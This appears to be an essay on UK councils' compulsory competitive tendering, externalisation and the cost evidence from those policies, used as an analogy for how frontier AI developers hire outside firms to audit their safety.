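# Council outsourcing in the UK and the hiring of outside firms to audit AI safety

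## Council tendering and AI safety audits in outline

Compulsory competitive tendering (CCT) legally required UK councils to let private firms bid for certain work before giving it to their own workforce. It lasted from 1980 to the end of the 1990s, beginning with building and road repairs, spreading to refuse collection and school meals, and reaching the councils' lawyers and accountants by the mid-1990s. Whoever won, the council had to specify in advance what it wanted and then check whether the work met that specification.

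In a frontier AI audit, an outside firm uses non-public information to check the safety and security claims of a company that builds the most capable AI models. Councils and AI developers have little in common, but both pay outsiders for work whose quality is hard to see, on terms set beforehand. Councils have two decades of experience with this, while AI developers have barely started.

### What councils did, and what the law opened to bids

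A UK council is an elected local authority. Depending on its type, it runs schools, arranges care for old people, lets houses, mends roads and empties bins. In 2003, councils accounted for about a quarter of all public spending in England and Wales, according to the minister Nick Raynsford (*Local Government Bill*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament's debates). Residents pay for part of this through a local tax, called rates in the 1980s and council tax today.

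Before 1980, a council could give manual work to its own employees with no general duty to check whether anyone else would do it for less. The Conservative government elected in 1979 removed that freedom in stages.

| Year | Measure | Work opened to outside bids |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Local Government, Planning and Land Act | Construction, building maintenance, highways |
| 1988 | Local Government Act | Refuse collection, street cleaning, cleaning of buildings, catering, grounds maintenance, vehicle repair |
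| 1989 | Order under the 1988 Act | Management of sports and leisure facilities |
| 1994 | Orders under the 1988 Act | Housing management, parking, vehicle fleets, security, legal services, construction and property services |
| 1995 | Order under the 1988 Act | Finance, information technology, personnel |
| 1999 | Local Government Act | None: the Act abolished CCT in England and Wales |

The 1988 service categories were broad. Public Service Action (1987), a labour-movement magazine that campaigned against privatisation, found that in the draft bill "catering" included meals on wheels as well as school dinners, and street cleaning included emptying gullies and washing traffic signs. The government put the cost of the listed services at nearly £3 billion a year and promised to leave out core services such as teaching, policing and planning control.

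Compulsory tendering was extended to professional services after a 1991 White Paper, *Competing for Quality*, and the Local Government Act 1992. Ministers then added the services one by one to the list in the *Local Government Act 1988*, and bidding for each began some time later. London boroughs and metropolitan districts had to begin with construction and property services in April 1996, at the start of a three-year programme, according to Estates Gazette's *What is compulsory competitive tendering?*, a guide for surveyors from about that time. A council could withhold from bidding 35 per cent of such a service, or £450,000 worth a year if that was more. This was meant to ensure that the council still employed people who could understand and check the contractors' work, known as the intelligent client.

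The duty to tender applied only to councils that wanted to use their own staff. Councils willing to hand the whole service to a contractor were exempt from most of the rules. By February 1988, ministers already suspected that some councils were planning to set up their own companies to avoid the bidding (Hansard, 1988).

### One tender from start to finish

Under compulsory competitive tendering (CCT), a council that wanted its own crews to keep collecting refuse in 1990 had to divide its staff into a client side and a direct service organisation (DSO). The client side wrote the specification, let the contract and checked the work. The DSO, which the statutes call by an older name, direct labour organisation, was the workforce itself, run as a trading unit with separate accounts so that it could bid. These jobs had not been clearly separated before CCT, and Estates Gazette counted the split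 among the policy's major effects on how councils worked.

The client side drafts a specification describing the rounds, the standard of work and how long the job will run. It advertises the work in a local newspaper and a trade journal. Anyone may read the specification free of charge, and firms that want the work tell the council. Between three and six months after the notice, the council invites bids. If more than three outside firms have responded, it must invite at least three of them; otherwise it must invite them all.

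The DSO must also submit a written bid. Client-side staff compare the bids while keeping the DSO at arm's length, and the Act forbids the council to do anything that restricts, distorts or prevents competition. The council need not take the lowest price. When Nicholas Ridley, the Secretary of State for the Environment, introduced the bill in July 1987, he assured MPs that a council could turn down a cheaper tender in favour of its DSO if it could justify the choice (Hansard, *Local Government Bill*, 1987). In practice, Estates Gazette reported, price was "clearly the overriding factor".

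If an outside firm wins, it signs a contract. By the mid-1990s most people in the field also accepted that the firm had to take on the existing staff on their existing terms, under the 1981 TUPE regulations. If the DSO wins, statutory rules take the place of a contract, because a council cannot contract with itself. The DSO must keep to the published specification. The council must keep a separate account for the work and make the financial return the minister sets, usually a percentage on capital. Each year it reports the result, and its auditor gives a written opinion on whether it met the target. A losing firm can ask for the figures in every bid. As the heaviest sanction, ministers can order the DSO to close, which they did twice in the first six years of the 1980 Act.

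Whoever wins, the council's client-side staff monitor the work by checking the rounds against the specification. If an outside firm falls short, they can deduct money where the contract allows it and, ultimately, terminate the contract. The Act's six conditions for in-house work don't specify how, or how often, anyone should monitor it. When the stated period ends, a council that still wants to use its own crews goes through the whole sequence again.

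### The argument over compulsion

Ministers promised better services for less money. Ridley told MPs that free markets produce more choice and higher productivity, and he hoped to save at least a tenth of the cost of the listed services. He also thought writing a specification was valuable in itself, since few councils had ever said precisely what they were aiming for. The government turned to compulsion after spending years asking councils to try competition, which most had declined to do. Michael Howard, the local government minister, told the Commons in November 1987 that without compulsion the vast majority of local services would never face a market test (Hansard 1987). Burton recalls in *Dromey's legacy in council history* that Conservatives also had a political grievance, because they saw overmanned services dominated by town hall unions, many of which also controlled the local Labour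 party.

Labour's John Cunningham replied that the savings would come out of the wages and conditions of low-paid workers, many of them women or from ethnic minorities, and that standards would drop. He doubted there would be much competition, because two holding companies, BET and the Hawley group, dominated the market. He also objected to ministers second-guessing thousands of elected councillors, and said every local authority association opposed the policy, whichever party controlled it.

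Oddly, both camps were confident that monitoring contractors would work, though neither had much evidence for this. Ridley said that it was "easy to develop sophisticated systems" to make contractors deliver the specification. Public Service Action, which was looking for ways to fight contractors, noted that the bill left councils wide scope to set performance conditions and financial penalties, and judged that firms were more vulnerable to these than to political conditions.

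CCT did not survive the change of government that followed Labour's 1997 election win, although Estates Gazette had reported in the mid-1990s that most commentators expected it to. In January 1999 the minister Hilary Armstrong conceded to MPs that CCT had produced some efficiencies, but said that "contracts became straitjackets" and that too often it had meant the cheapest service rather than the most cost-effective (Hansard, 1999).

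She replaced CCT with Best Value, which the explanatory notes to the *Local Government Act 1999* describe as a duty to secure continuous improvement in everything a council does, with regard to economy, efficiency and effectiveness. Councils had to challenge whether a service was needed, consult residents about it, compare it with what others achieved, and use competition where that helped. Auditors and inspectors would check the results, and ministers could step in where a council failed badly. The CCT provisions lapsed on 2 January 2000, the date given in the House of Lords' *Local Government Bill*.

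The law professor Christopher Bovis partly blamed the councils. In *Replacing CCT with 'best value'*, he pointed out that they had always been free to weigh quality along with price, and that in the vast majority of cases they chose the lowest offer anyway. He thought compulsion had also made the two sides hostile to each other. His point about price is fair, but taking the cheapest bid was safer, because a council that preferred its own more expensive DSO had to be ready to defend the choice to a minister who could close the DSO.

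### What a frontier AI audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains such models or significantly extends what they can do. A company that only builds a product on another company's model is not a frontier developer.

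By their definition, an auditor verifies particular claims, such as how much computing power was used to train a model, and evaluates the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, which may be regulations, industry practice or the company's own safety policy. Both tasks require deep and secure access to non-public information, such as the model's internals, governance records and interviews with staff. The risks considered include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

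This is a proposal for what audits should become. Several of its many co-authors work at organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the idea being adopted. Their definitions are still useful, because people often call quite different things an audit.

A capability test is narrower than an audit. Testers might give a model a set of hacking problems and count how many it solves. An audit may include such tests, but it also covers the company around the model, including who could steal a copy, how staff use versions that are never released to the public, and whether anyone can delay a launch on safety grounds. A good score for the released model is little reassurance if the danger lies in a stronger one that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part in this way an abstraction error.

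A company's own reviewers can see almost everything, but their employer wants to ship the product and may press them to narrow the scope or sign off early. Outside researchers usually have less of a stake in the outcome but far less access. An audit is meant to combine independence with access, and how far it succeeds varies. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. AAL-1 matched the industry's best practice in January 2026. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

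### Principals and agents

Economists call the difficulty in both purchases a principal-agent problem. A principal wants something done and an agent does it for them. The problem arises when the agent would gain by doing something else and the principal cannot see enough to tell.

A council might pay a firm a fixed sum to sweep every street once a week. The firm saves wages each time it skips a back lane, and the council finds out only if an inspector walks down that lane or a resident complains. To prevent this, the council can specify that back lanes must be swept and monitor the work enough that the firm would expect to lose more than it saves by skipping them.

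An insurer deciding whether to cover a frontier developer cannot read the developer's internal records, so it relies on an auditor's report. The auditor knows how many of those records it read, but the insurer sees only the conclusion. In this respect the auditor is in the same position as the sweeper, but it was hired by the developer rather than by the insurer. The developer would probably like a clean report and may be free to choose another auditor next time.

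The question is whether the problems councils had in specifying and monitoring outsourced services recur when frontier developers hire outside firms to audit their safety. A council that buys bad street sweeping gets dirty streets and angry voters, so it has at least some reason to write a tight specification and enforce it. A developer that buys a lenient audit may be getting what it wanted, while people outside the contract bear the harm. The council record might therefore understate the problem with safety audits. It might also exaggerate it, because auditors, unlike street sweepers, sell their judgement and reputation.

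## Council departments turned into separate companies

Councils' own workforces won most of the contracts under compulsory competitive tendering (CCT), although people often remember it as the policy that handed council services to private firms. The Centre for Public Services (1997), a Sheffield research group that favoured in-house services, put the workforces' share at 75 per cent. The European Services Strategy Unit's *Contractors Audit*, a count of 448 contracts made while CCT was in force, put it at 81 per cent.

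Some councils instead used externalisation. They transferred a whole service, with its staff and often its vehicles and depots, to a separate company, then bought the service back from that company under contract, which is called contracting back. The councils' direct service organisations (DSOs) did not bid.

A council that gave up its staff in this way escaped the CCT rules. European procurement law still required it to advertise large contracts, and the TUPE regulations still protected the employees. But the council no longer had an in-house bid to compare with the contractors' offers. According to the Centre, most of the DSOs sold in the 1990s had kept their work in a proper CCT contest.

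Suppose a district council sells its direct service organisation for refuse collection in 1994. Contractors offer one price to buy the lorries and depot and another to run the service. The winner signs a contract for five or ten years and takes on the crews, who keep driving the same lorries round the same streets. The council keeps a few staff to check the work. When the contract ends, it can change contractor, but it no longer has its own workforce to bid for the work.

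### Who owned the companies, and who could lose money

Councils used several kinds of arm's-length company, meaning a body legally separate from the council that runs a service for it.

| Form | Who owns it | Who controls it | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management buyout | Mainly its managers, with banks or venture capital firms and sometimes staff | The managers, as directors | Managers and investors; staff, through their jobs; the council, which must replace the service |
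| Trade sale | An existing contractor | The contractor | The contractor, unless it fails or pulls out |
| Joint venture | A contractor and the council, which typically holds 20 to 50 per cent | Usually the contractor | Both partners |
| Leisure trust | No shareholders; the council keeps the buildings | An independent board on which councillors are a minority | The trust's reserves, then often the council |
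| Arm's-length housing management organisation | Normally the council, which also keeps the homes | A board of tenants, councillors and independent members | The council's housing account |
| Council-owned trading company | One or more councils | Directors whom the council appoints | The council, as shareholder and often as lender |

Owning shares did not always give employees control. Public Service Action (1989) reported that at Bath, where managers bought out the DSO, employees held 15 per cent of the shares and had two seats on the board, but the managers ran the firm. Managers in such deals often put in only £10,000 to £20,000 each and raised the rest from banks and venture capital firms. Woodspring in Somerset spread ownership more widely in 1993. Staff took 45 per cent of the shares, and the managers and a venture capital firm split the rest equally. Within three years the company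 was in financial trouble, and the French-owned contractor Sita bought it.

In a trade sale, the contract could be very large for the firm that won it, although selling to an established business looks safer for the council. In January 1997 the London borough of Lambeth chose Serviceteam, which had a turnover of only £80m, for a ten-year, £350m deal covering 2,000 staff. The Centre reports that Serviceteam had originally come second to Sita, but Sita raised its price to cover the risk of changes in employment law. Serviceteam agreed to carry that risk itself. Lambeth and Serviceteam planned a joint venture company with a council representative on its board, and said they would share any savings equally.

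A council that shares in a partnership's gains may also share in its losses. A 1994 report to councillors in Ealing, also in London, warned that under a partnership the council would be less certain of the final cost and have weaker sanctions if relations broke down. The council went ahead, and the partner company's 1995 accounts showed the two sides were disputing nearly £1m in payments.

In a leisure trust, the council leases its pools and sports halls to a non-profit organisation, usually for a nominal rent. The European Services Strategy Unit's *Leisure and library trusts* (2008) explains that the council also pays an annual grant to cover the gap between what users pay and what the service costs. UNISON Barnet's *The impact and performance of management buyouts, social enterprises and mutual models* (2010), a briefing by a union branch that opposed such transfers, attributes virtually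 all the savings to relief from business rates and VAT. Councillors hold less than a fifth of the seats on the board, and company law requires every board member to put the trust's interests before the council's.

Arm's-length housing management organisations came later, from 2002, when the government offered extra money for repairs to councils that separated the management of their homes from ownership. The council remains the landlord and pays the organisation a fee to collect rents and arrange repairs. Kensington and Chelsea used a variant, with tenants as its members, to manage blocks including Grenfell Tower. By early 1997, 73 councils had already gone further and sold their homes. A housing association that buys the homes becomes the landlord and is funded by the rents, so the council does not pay it to manage them.

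### How much of a company a council could own

In the 1980s the law barely regulated these arrangements. In November 1989 an MP asked what stopped a district council from selling assets to its former officers without a tender. The minister, David Heathcoat-Amory, replied that councils owed a general duty to their ratepayers but that there were "no special rules on sales to former officers" (Hansard, 1989). He pointed to a new Act that would regulate councils' interests in companies.

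Under that law, the *Local Government and Housing Act 1989*, a council controls a company if it commands most of the votes or can appoint most of the directors. It influences a company if people associated with the council have at least 20 per cent of the votes or board seats and the company depends on the council commercially, for example for more than half of its turnover. Associated people include serving councillors and officers, and anyone who was a councillor in the past four years. Ministers can regulate both kinds of company. Outside certain authorised categories, a council also needs ministerial approval to take even a minority stake.

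A company made out of a council department nearly always got most of its income from that council, so it met the commercial condition from the start. Whether it escaped regulation then depended on whether the council's holding crossed the 20 per cent line. The Centre's 1997 guide to the options describes an arm's-length company as one in which the council holds up to 20 per cent, and warns of "highly complicated arrangements" above that. The rules were probably meant to stop councils from hiding behind companies, but they also gave councils a reason to give up control of companies that their residents relied on.

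The Act defines "arm's length company" more narrowly, as a company that the council controls but has resolved not to interfere with. Its directors serve for at least two years, no more than a fifth of them may be councillors or officers, and it must try to make a specified return on its assets.

Later procurement law pushes councils the other way. Since 2003 they have had a general power to trade through a company. According to a paper published by Bradford Council, they must first approve a business case, and they must recover the cost of any staff, premises or supplies they lend to the company. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, in force since February 2025, a council can also buy from such a company without a tender if it controls the company and the company does more than 80 per cent of its work for the council or for other bodies the council controls. Government guidance on *Exempted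 contracts* gives the local authority trading company as an example.

Lawyers call this the Teckal exemption, after a 1999 European court case. Local Government Lawyer's *Procurement Act 2023* notes that the exemption was copied into the Act from earlier regulations. In 1988 ministers had worried that councils would set up companies to avoid competition. Councils may now set up companies for that purpose, provided they keep the control that the 1989 Act had encouraged them to give up.

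### How many transfers there were

Frier and Birley, in a 1999 article that UNISON Barnet quotes, counted 38 management buyouts from local authorities by September 1994, 26 of them completed between 1988 and 1990. They attributed the later decline to bad publicity and a critical report from the Audit Commission, the public body that oversaw councils' auditors.

Sales to established firms followed. The Centre for Public Services found 58 transfers of white-collar work in 45 authorities, about one council in ten, between 1992 and 1997. Most were in architecture, engineering, finance and computing. It also found 46 sales of DSOs, of which Sita held 15. It estimated that white-collar transfers, DSO sales and manual-service buyouts together moved 27,800 staff, with contracts worth £711m a year.

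The public-service union UNISON commissioned this study, partly so that externalisation would become "a major trade union issue". The researchers had actual figures for only about 18,400 staff and £448m. They assumed an average figure for every transfer without one. They relied partly on press reports, and newspapers are more likely to cover a big transfer than a small one, so the transfers without figures may well have been smaller than average. If so, the true total lies between the two sets of figures. Neither set includes leisure trusts or housing.

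On any of these counts, only a minority of councils chose externalisation. Nearly all the sales of DSOs and white-collar departments happened south of a line from the Wash to the West Midlands, and Conservatives ran most of the councils involved. The Centre thought sales were concentrated in the south partly because more contractors competed for council work there, so there were more willing buyers.

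### Why councils and their managers wanted it

Managers could earn more if their departments became companies. A Westminster council report from February 1997 described a recent tender in which a leading outside bidder planned to pay its contract manager roughly double what the existing service manager earned. Share options and profit-sharing could add to that. A company could also look for customers anywhere, while the law restricted how a council department could earn outside income.

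Many councils sold their DSO because they feared it would lose its contracts one at a time, and selling it whole might get better terms for the staff. Bristol feared losing its street-cleansing contract, which supplied 65 per cent of the work of the council's transport service. That loss would have wrecked the transport service, so the council sold almost everything together, including services that nobody would otherwise have thought of selling. Some of the Bristol unions actively supported the sale.

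Other councils wanted the cash from selling depots and vehicles, or hoped the buyer would bring in jobs. Capita, an outsourcing company, spent £250,000 converting Erith Town Hall in Bexley into a regional centre, where it planned to process work for neighbouring councils too. Councils facing abolition or merger in the reorganisation of the 1990s sometimes sold departments before their successors could decide whether to do so. Some politicians believed on principle that a council should buy services rather than provide them.

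The Centre dismissed most of these reasons and described externalisation as a management-led initiative with little political debate. Its evidence came mainly from interviews with trade union officials in sixteen councils, who were unlikely to judge the managers favourably. But it made one good argument against the most common public explanation, shortage of money. Budget cuts hit every council, and many of those with the deepest cuts sold nothing. The Centre thought a sale needed four things: pressure from CCT, a willing buyer, a DSO already run like a business, and senior managers who wanted to go. It accepted that cuts mattered for leisure trusts, because of the tax savings.

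Transfers continued after the duty to tender ended in 2000, so avoiding CCT was not the only motive. CIPFA, the accountancy body for public finance, wrote in a 2015 guide that by the time CCT was abolished, many councils that had never outsourced before were doing so voluntarily.

### When the managers became the sellers

A management buyout created a conflict of interest that an ordinary sale did not. The head of a council's catering service, for example, knew what a school meal cost, which kitchens were inefficient and how much the council would pay if pressed. The same manager might help write the specification, which determined how demanding the contract would be, and would normally prepare the in-house bid. Managers who decided to buy the service gained from a loose specification, a weak in-house bid and a high contract price, and they could influence all three. The council then had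 to judge their offer without the advice of the people who knew most about the service.

Managers could still have a conflict of interest after their buyout bid failed. Public Service Action pointed out that they might return to the client side and monitor the firm that had beaten them. It wanted councils to suspend managers who were planning a buyout as soon as they declared an interest. The magazine opposed buyouts on principle, but the Audit Commission gave similar advice on this point.

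In its 1988 advice to auditors, the Commission said a council should put the work out to competitive tender before agreeing to a buyout, since otherwise it could not know whether the managers' offer was the best available. It also said managers planning a buyout should not help to prepare the in-house bid. Its 1990 report, *Public Interest or Private Gain*, went further. According to the Centre's summary, the Commission doubted whether managers could lawfully organise a buyout in council time and said they should stop managing the service, suggesting suspension or resignation. Councils also had to consider the sale price, the prices they would pay afterwards and the cost to them if the company collapsed.

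A case in Bradford had already shown why this was needed. The council's school meals service employed more than 1,600 people and had to go out to tender in 1989. Two senior catering managers drew up most of the specification and then prepared the in-house bid. The only private firm that had seemed serious dropped out, so theirs was the only bid by the March deadline. The two managers then announced that they wanted to buy the service. They had been working on the buyout while preparing the bid, and they were not willing to compete with anyone, including a new in-house team. Public Service Action reported that the planned company also wanted the council's welfare transport and vehicle maintenance.

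Meanwhile, the council accepted the in-house bid. That autumn outside consultants advised it to suspend the buyout talks, and the Centre's 1997 list of completed buyouts doesn't include Bradford. The arrangement would have been unsafe even if both managers had been scrupulous, because they had written the terms and controlled the only rival bid, and no outside firm was left to test their price.

The practice continued despite the guidance. When Croydon later transferred its finance department to a joint venture between its staff and the accountants Touche Ross, none of the managers had to leave the council while they prepared their bid.

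Inside knowledge mattered less where the managers faced real competition. In Kensington and Chelsea, three managers bid £7.2m a year for the refuse and street-cleaning contract, which was the highest of six tenders and twice the lowest. In Wandsworth, a buyout team's bid for the leisure centres lost to the DSO's by about £420,000 a year. A tender could therefore protect the council if others also bid, but contractors were sometimes reluctant to spend money bidding against insiders.

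In a buyout, the seller knows the service better than the buyer does. In a frontier AI audit, it is mostly the buyer who knows more, because the developer buys the audit and knows its own models and staff far better than the auditor does. A developer that drafts the scope of its own audit is therefore somewhat like the Bradford managers, since it can influence the standard by which others will judge it.

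### What became of the companies

The Bath company collapsed in July 1990, about eighteen months after the managers had set it up. Public Service Action (1990) reported that the company had a £1.75m contract with its old council and had bid unsuccessfully for about 50 others around the country. It also reported that all 170 staff lost their jobs, though the Centre later put the figure at 129. The council hired other contractors instead of rebuilding its DSO.

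In West Wiltshire, managers set up separate companies for computing and legal services. *West Wiltshire District Council Libel Action*, a parliamentary motion by the MP Stuart Randall (1990), recorded the district auditor's finding that officers' advice to councillors had fallen short of the expected standard. The council went to court to recover at least £5m in assets from the computing company, took back its operations and software, and re-employed 33 of the 40 staff. Cambridgeshire had lent money to its own computing company, which failed in 1989 owing the county £382,500. An inquiry recommended that contracts with such companies be clearly defined and written down from the start.

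Few buyouts collapsed outright, though. Of the 16 manual-service buyouts that the Centre listed in 1997, two had failed and other firms had taken over five. According to a survey by the Centre for Management Buy-out Research, between 1988 and 1994 about a quarter of local authority buyouts ended in a resale or a stock-market flotation, and nearly 3 per cent in receivership. A council that had sold to managers it knew was thus much more likely to end up with a new owner to deal with than a bankrupt one. As late as 2010, Barnet was considering a buyout for its planning and regulatory services, although these later went to a joint venture with Capita.

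Leisure trusts became more common than buyouts, and there were about 90 by 2006. Some did well, including Greenwich Leisure, one of the first, which grew into a contractor for a dozen London boroughs. When a trust failed, the council usually had to step in, because it still owned the pools and residents still wanted to use them. Chiltern District Council wrote off £1.2m and ended its trust in 2004 after refusing to pay it a higher fee. Enfield's trust went into liquidation in 2006. A subsidiary in East Hertfordshire had run up a £500,000 deficit in the first year of a five-year contract, and the council there had to move the service to a neighbouring trust.

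Gyms and leisure centres closed on 20 March 2020 because of the pandemic, and trusts that were charities could not get much of the government's business support. The Local Government Association, the councils' national body, says only a small number of trusts failed, largely because they had reserves and councils supported them. Others gave up particular contracts to save the rest, and some councils took services back in an emergency. The Association's guide to doing this lists what a council may suddenly have to replace, from payroll and membership systems to staff uniforms. It suggests a council-owned trading company as one possible way to run the service afterwards.

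Such companies carry a different risk, because the council owns them and often lends to them as well as buying from them. Nottingham's energy supplier, Robin Hood Energy, collapsed in 2020 and cost the council tens of millions of pounds. In the same year Croydon, which had lent roughly £200m to its housing developer, Brick by Brick, declared that it could not balance its budget. Auditors criticised both councils for failing to challenge their own companies. Both companies were new commercial ventures, not former departments, so they are weak evidence about contracting back. But they do show a weakness of ownership as a safeguard. It is harder for a council to close its own failing company than to dismiss a failing contractor, because closing the company means admitting that the council's loans may be lost.

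Several councils have also taken their housing companies back, including Nottingham and Tower Hamlets in 2023 and Newcastle in 2024. Not all of these companies had failed. After the Grenfell fire, ministers tightened social housing regulation, and a council answers to the regulator for its homes whoever manages them. This kind of transfer is also far easier to reverse than a trade sale, because the council still owns the homes and, in most cases, the company.

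## What tendering did to cost and quality

In 1987 ministers hoped that compulsory competitive tendering (CCT) would save at least a tenth of the cost of the listed services. Later estimates of the saving run from about 6 per cent, averaged over all manual services, to more than 20 per cent for refuse collection alone. One research group calculated that CCT cost the public purse twice as much as it saved. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different services and counted different things as costs. But they don't show how much of the saving came from efficiency. Few researchers measured quality, and most of those who tried asked people for their opinion.

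### Refuse collection

Economists studied refuse collection more than any other council service. *The Impact of Contracting Out on the Costs of Refuse Collection Services* (Reeves and Barrow, 2000) calls the service relatively simple to analyse, and the accountancy body CIPFA surveyed its costs every year.

Domberger, Meadowcroft and Thompson (1986) compared the cost of refuse collection in more than 300 councils in 1984 and 1985, when tendering for it was still voluntary. Using 16 variables to allow for differences such as the size of the service and the region, they found that private contractors cost 22 per cent less than councils that had never tendered, and in-house teams that had won a tender cost 17 per cent less. The councils that expected to save most may have been the first to volunteer, so these figures are a poor guide to what compulsory tendering would do elsewhere.

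Cubbin, Domberger and Meadowcroft (1987) then asked where the savings came from. They used data envelopment analysis to compare each council with those that collected similar amounts of refuse using the fewest workers and vehicles. They concluded that most of the saving came from getting more work out of each worker and vehicle, rather than from lower wages.

Szymanski and Wilkins, who followed refuse costs from 1984 to 1988, also found that contracting out saved about 20 per cent. Wilson's doctoral thesis, *A Critical Evaluation of Compulsory Competitive Tendering* (1998), reports their estimate that contracting out every refuse service would have saved more than £100m a year. But the savings began to reverse after about four years, when most of the first contracts came up for renegotiation. Szymanski and Wilkins thought firms had underbid, deliberately or by accident. According to the Centre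 for Public Services' *A review of the experience of Compulsory Competitive Tendering* (1994), the savings were insignificant by the time of renewal, yet more than half of these contracts went back to the same firms. It also cites a finding that seven of the twelve main refuse and street-cleaning contractors had made major losses on council work by 1992.

Neither Wilson nor Reeves and Barrow mentions an outside sponsor for these refuse studies.

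Once tendering became compulsory, the estimated savings were at least as large. Bello and Szymanski (1996) compared the last full year before tendering with the first full year after it and found that costs fell by 22 per cent. After allowing for changes in the service, they estimated that tendering itself cut costs by 27 to 34 per cent. Walsh and Davis (1993), working for the Department of the Environment, found a saving on refuse of only 11.3 per cent, from 22 observations. They had to rely partly on interviews because councils found it hard to supply the figures, and often they could get only estimates.

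The savings seem to have lasted longer where a private firm won the contract than where the council's own direct service organisation (DSO) did. *The impact of compulsory competitive tendering on refuse collection services* (Szymanski, 1996) used data on 365 English councils from 1984 to 1994. Costs under private firms were still well below their old level after five years, while the saving under DSOs had gone by the third year.

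### Fourteen years of hospital cleaning

The best long-run evidence comes from the health service, not from councils. Scottish hospitals also had to put their cleaning and catering out to tender, and in-house teams could bid. Angeles and Milne (2015), in *Tracking cost savings from competitive tendering in the short and long run*, followed 136 of these hospitals from 1985 to 1998, with early funding from the Nuffield Foundation. They used recorded costs, such as pounds per square metre cleaned, rather than the prices in the winning bids. They compared each hospital's costs with its own earlier costs, adjusted for its size and number of patients, and estimated a separate effect for each year of a contract.

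In the first full year of a first contract, hospital cleaning cost 23 per cent less than before. The saving then shrank, and after four to six years no clear saving remained. It returned when hospitals tendered a second time, reaching 28 per cent. These are the largest estimates. Allowing for changes that affected every hospital in a given year reduced the two peaks to 10 and 19 per cent. Catering savings peaked at about 10 per cent and disappeared within four or five years, and a second catering contract produced no reliable saving.

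As with refuse, private firms kept cleaning costs down for longer. At the 23 hospitals that used only private cleaning firms, costs fell by 35 per cent in the first full year and mostly stayed down. At the 98 that always used in-house teams, costs fell by 24 per cent and then gradually rose again. Private firms could set their own wages for much of the period, while national pay scales largely bound the in-house teams, so pay probably explains some of the difference. Angeles and Milne also suspect that awarding the work in-house fixed only the first year's budget, whereas a private firm had a binding contract for the whole term.

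Each extra bid for a contract was associated with a further fall in cost of 2.5 to 3 per cent. Repeating the tender helped with hospital cleaning but may not have helped with refuse. Angeles and Milne cite work by Gomez-Lobo and Szymanski suggesting that refuse costs were higher in the second round of contracts than in the first.

### Savings across all the manual services

Refuse was an unusually favourable case. Several surveys, backed by sponsors with very different sympathies, covered the whole range of manual services. Services to Community Action and Trade Unions, a Sheffield research group, wrote *The Price of Winning* (1989) for Manchester City Council. The *Local Government Chronicle*, a trade magazine, published a survey of contracts in 1990. The Department of the Environment paid for a survey by Walsh (1991), the follow-up by Walsh and Davis, and a 1997 study by the firm Austin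 Mayhead.

| Study | Who paid for it or published it | Sample | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester City Council | The council, with support from associations of metropolitan councils and direct labour organisations and from a research centre on local economies | 448 contracts | 6.6%, after the cost of tendering |
| *Local Government Chronicle* | The magazine | 476 contracts | 5.6% |
| Walsh | Department of the Environment | 40 councils, of which 24 had usable cost figures | 5.7%, or 7.0% after adjusting for items such as redundancy pay and equipment sales |
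| Walsh and Davis | Department of the Environment | Follow-up to Walsh's survey | 6.5% |
| Austin Mayhead | Department of the Environment | 38 councils | 6.5% in the first round of contracts, 9% in the second |

Researchers close to the unions and researchers paid by the government thus arrived at almost the same average. Bias does not easily explain this agreement, although both groups may have had some of the same measurement problems.

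Changes in cost varied widely around the average. In Walsh and Davis's study, costs fell in 64 per cent of cases, rose in 24 per cent and did not change in 12 per cent. In Walsh's earlier figures, the change in cost ranged from a 49 per cent fall to a 26 per cent rise. The savings also came mostly from a few services. In the *Local Government Chronicle* survey, refuse collection and building cleaning accounted for about three-quarters of the money saved. Catering contracts worth £297m saved only £0.5m. Walsh thought this was because councils had made their kitchens more efficient earlier in the 1980s.

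Most of these figures compare the old cost with the price in the winning bid, but councils often ended up paying a different amount. Walsh and Davis could compare estimated with final cost in 88 cases. The final cost was higher in 40 of them, lower in 36 and the same in 12.

A Conservative and a Labour minister both used the Austin Mayhead research, and neither mentioned that a third of the contracts had saved nothing. Sir Paul Beresford, the Conservative, published it in March 1997 and told MPs that savings had risen from 6.5 to 9 per cent and that most councils recognised an improvement in quality (Hansard, 1997). In a written reply that July, after Labour had taken office, Nick Raynsford put savings at 6 per cent for the first round and 9 per cent for the second, with "only minor improvements in service standards" (Hansard, 1997).

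### The cost of running the tenders

Councils also had to pay for the tendering itself. In Walsh and Davis's study, preparation cost 7.5 per cent of the first year's spending, or about 1.8 per cent of the value of the whole contract. These figures are too low because they leave out the general cost of officers' time, which was the main expense in most cases. But officers told Walsh that they would not need to repeat 50 to 60 per cent of the preparation when the contract came up again.

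It is unclear how much of the national saving this used up. In November 1995 Beresford claimed in Hansard (1995) that CCT had saved £400m to date. The Centre for Public Services had put the cost of tendering the seven original services between 1989 and 1993 at £325m, which would leave little of the saving. But councils had about £2bn of work a year under contract by the end of 1992, and 7.5 per cent of that is only £150m. Given what Walsh and Davis left out, the true cost probably lies between the two.

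Supervising the contracts also cost money. In the Austin Mayhead study, client-side staff cost less than 5 per cent of contract value. Not all of this should be subtracted from the saving, because councils had supervised their own crews before CCT. Chaundy and Uttley (1993) found that the cost of monitoring refuse collection fell from 5.8 per cent of the old budget to 4.3 per cent of the contract price. They estimated that refuse tendering saved 22 per cent, or 18.4 per cent after administrative costs. But only 37 of the 403 councils they approached replied, and only 14 supplied comparable costs.

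Small contracts were the most likely to lose money. In a survey by the Association of District Councils, tendering white-collar work worth £80,000 to £200,000 cost £15,000 to £50,000. *Contracts spread the red ink*, a newspaper report by Gosling, describes a CIPFA study of 11 public-sector contracts in Northern Ireland that saved 2 to 5 per cent but added 10 per cent in administrative costs. CIPFA also found that some apparent savings came from faulty accounts. One DSO was not paying for two-thirds of the central support it used, which made its service look cheaper than it was. In 27 cases from Great Britain that CIPFA's Northern Ireland branch examined, however, savings usually exceeded costs over the life of the contract.

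### Savings for councils, costs for the Treasury

The most serious challenge to the savings figures came from a study of women's employment. The Equal Opportunities Commission, a state-funded body, paid the Centre for Public Services to examine how CCT had affected jobs and pay in 39 councils. The researchers covered building cleaning, school catering, refuse collection and leisure management, and also calculated the effect on public finances.

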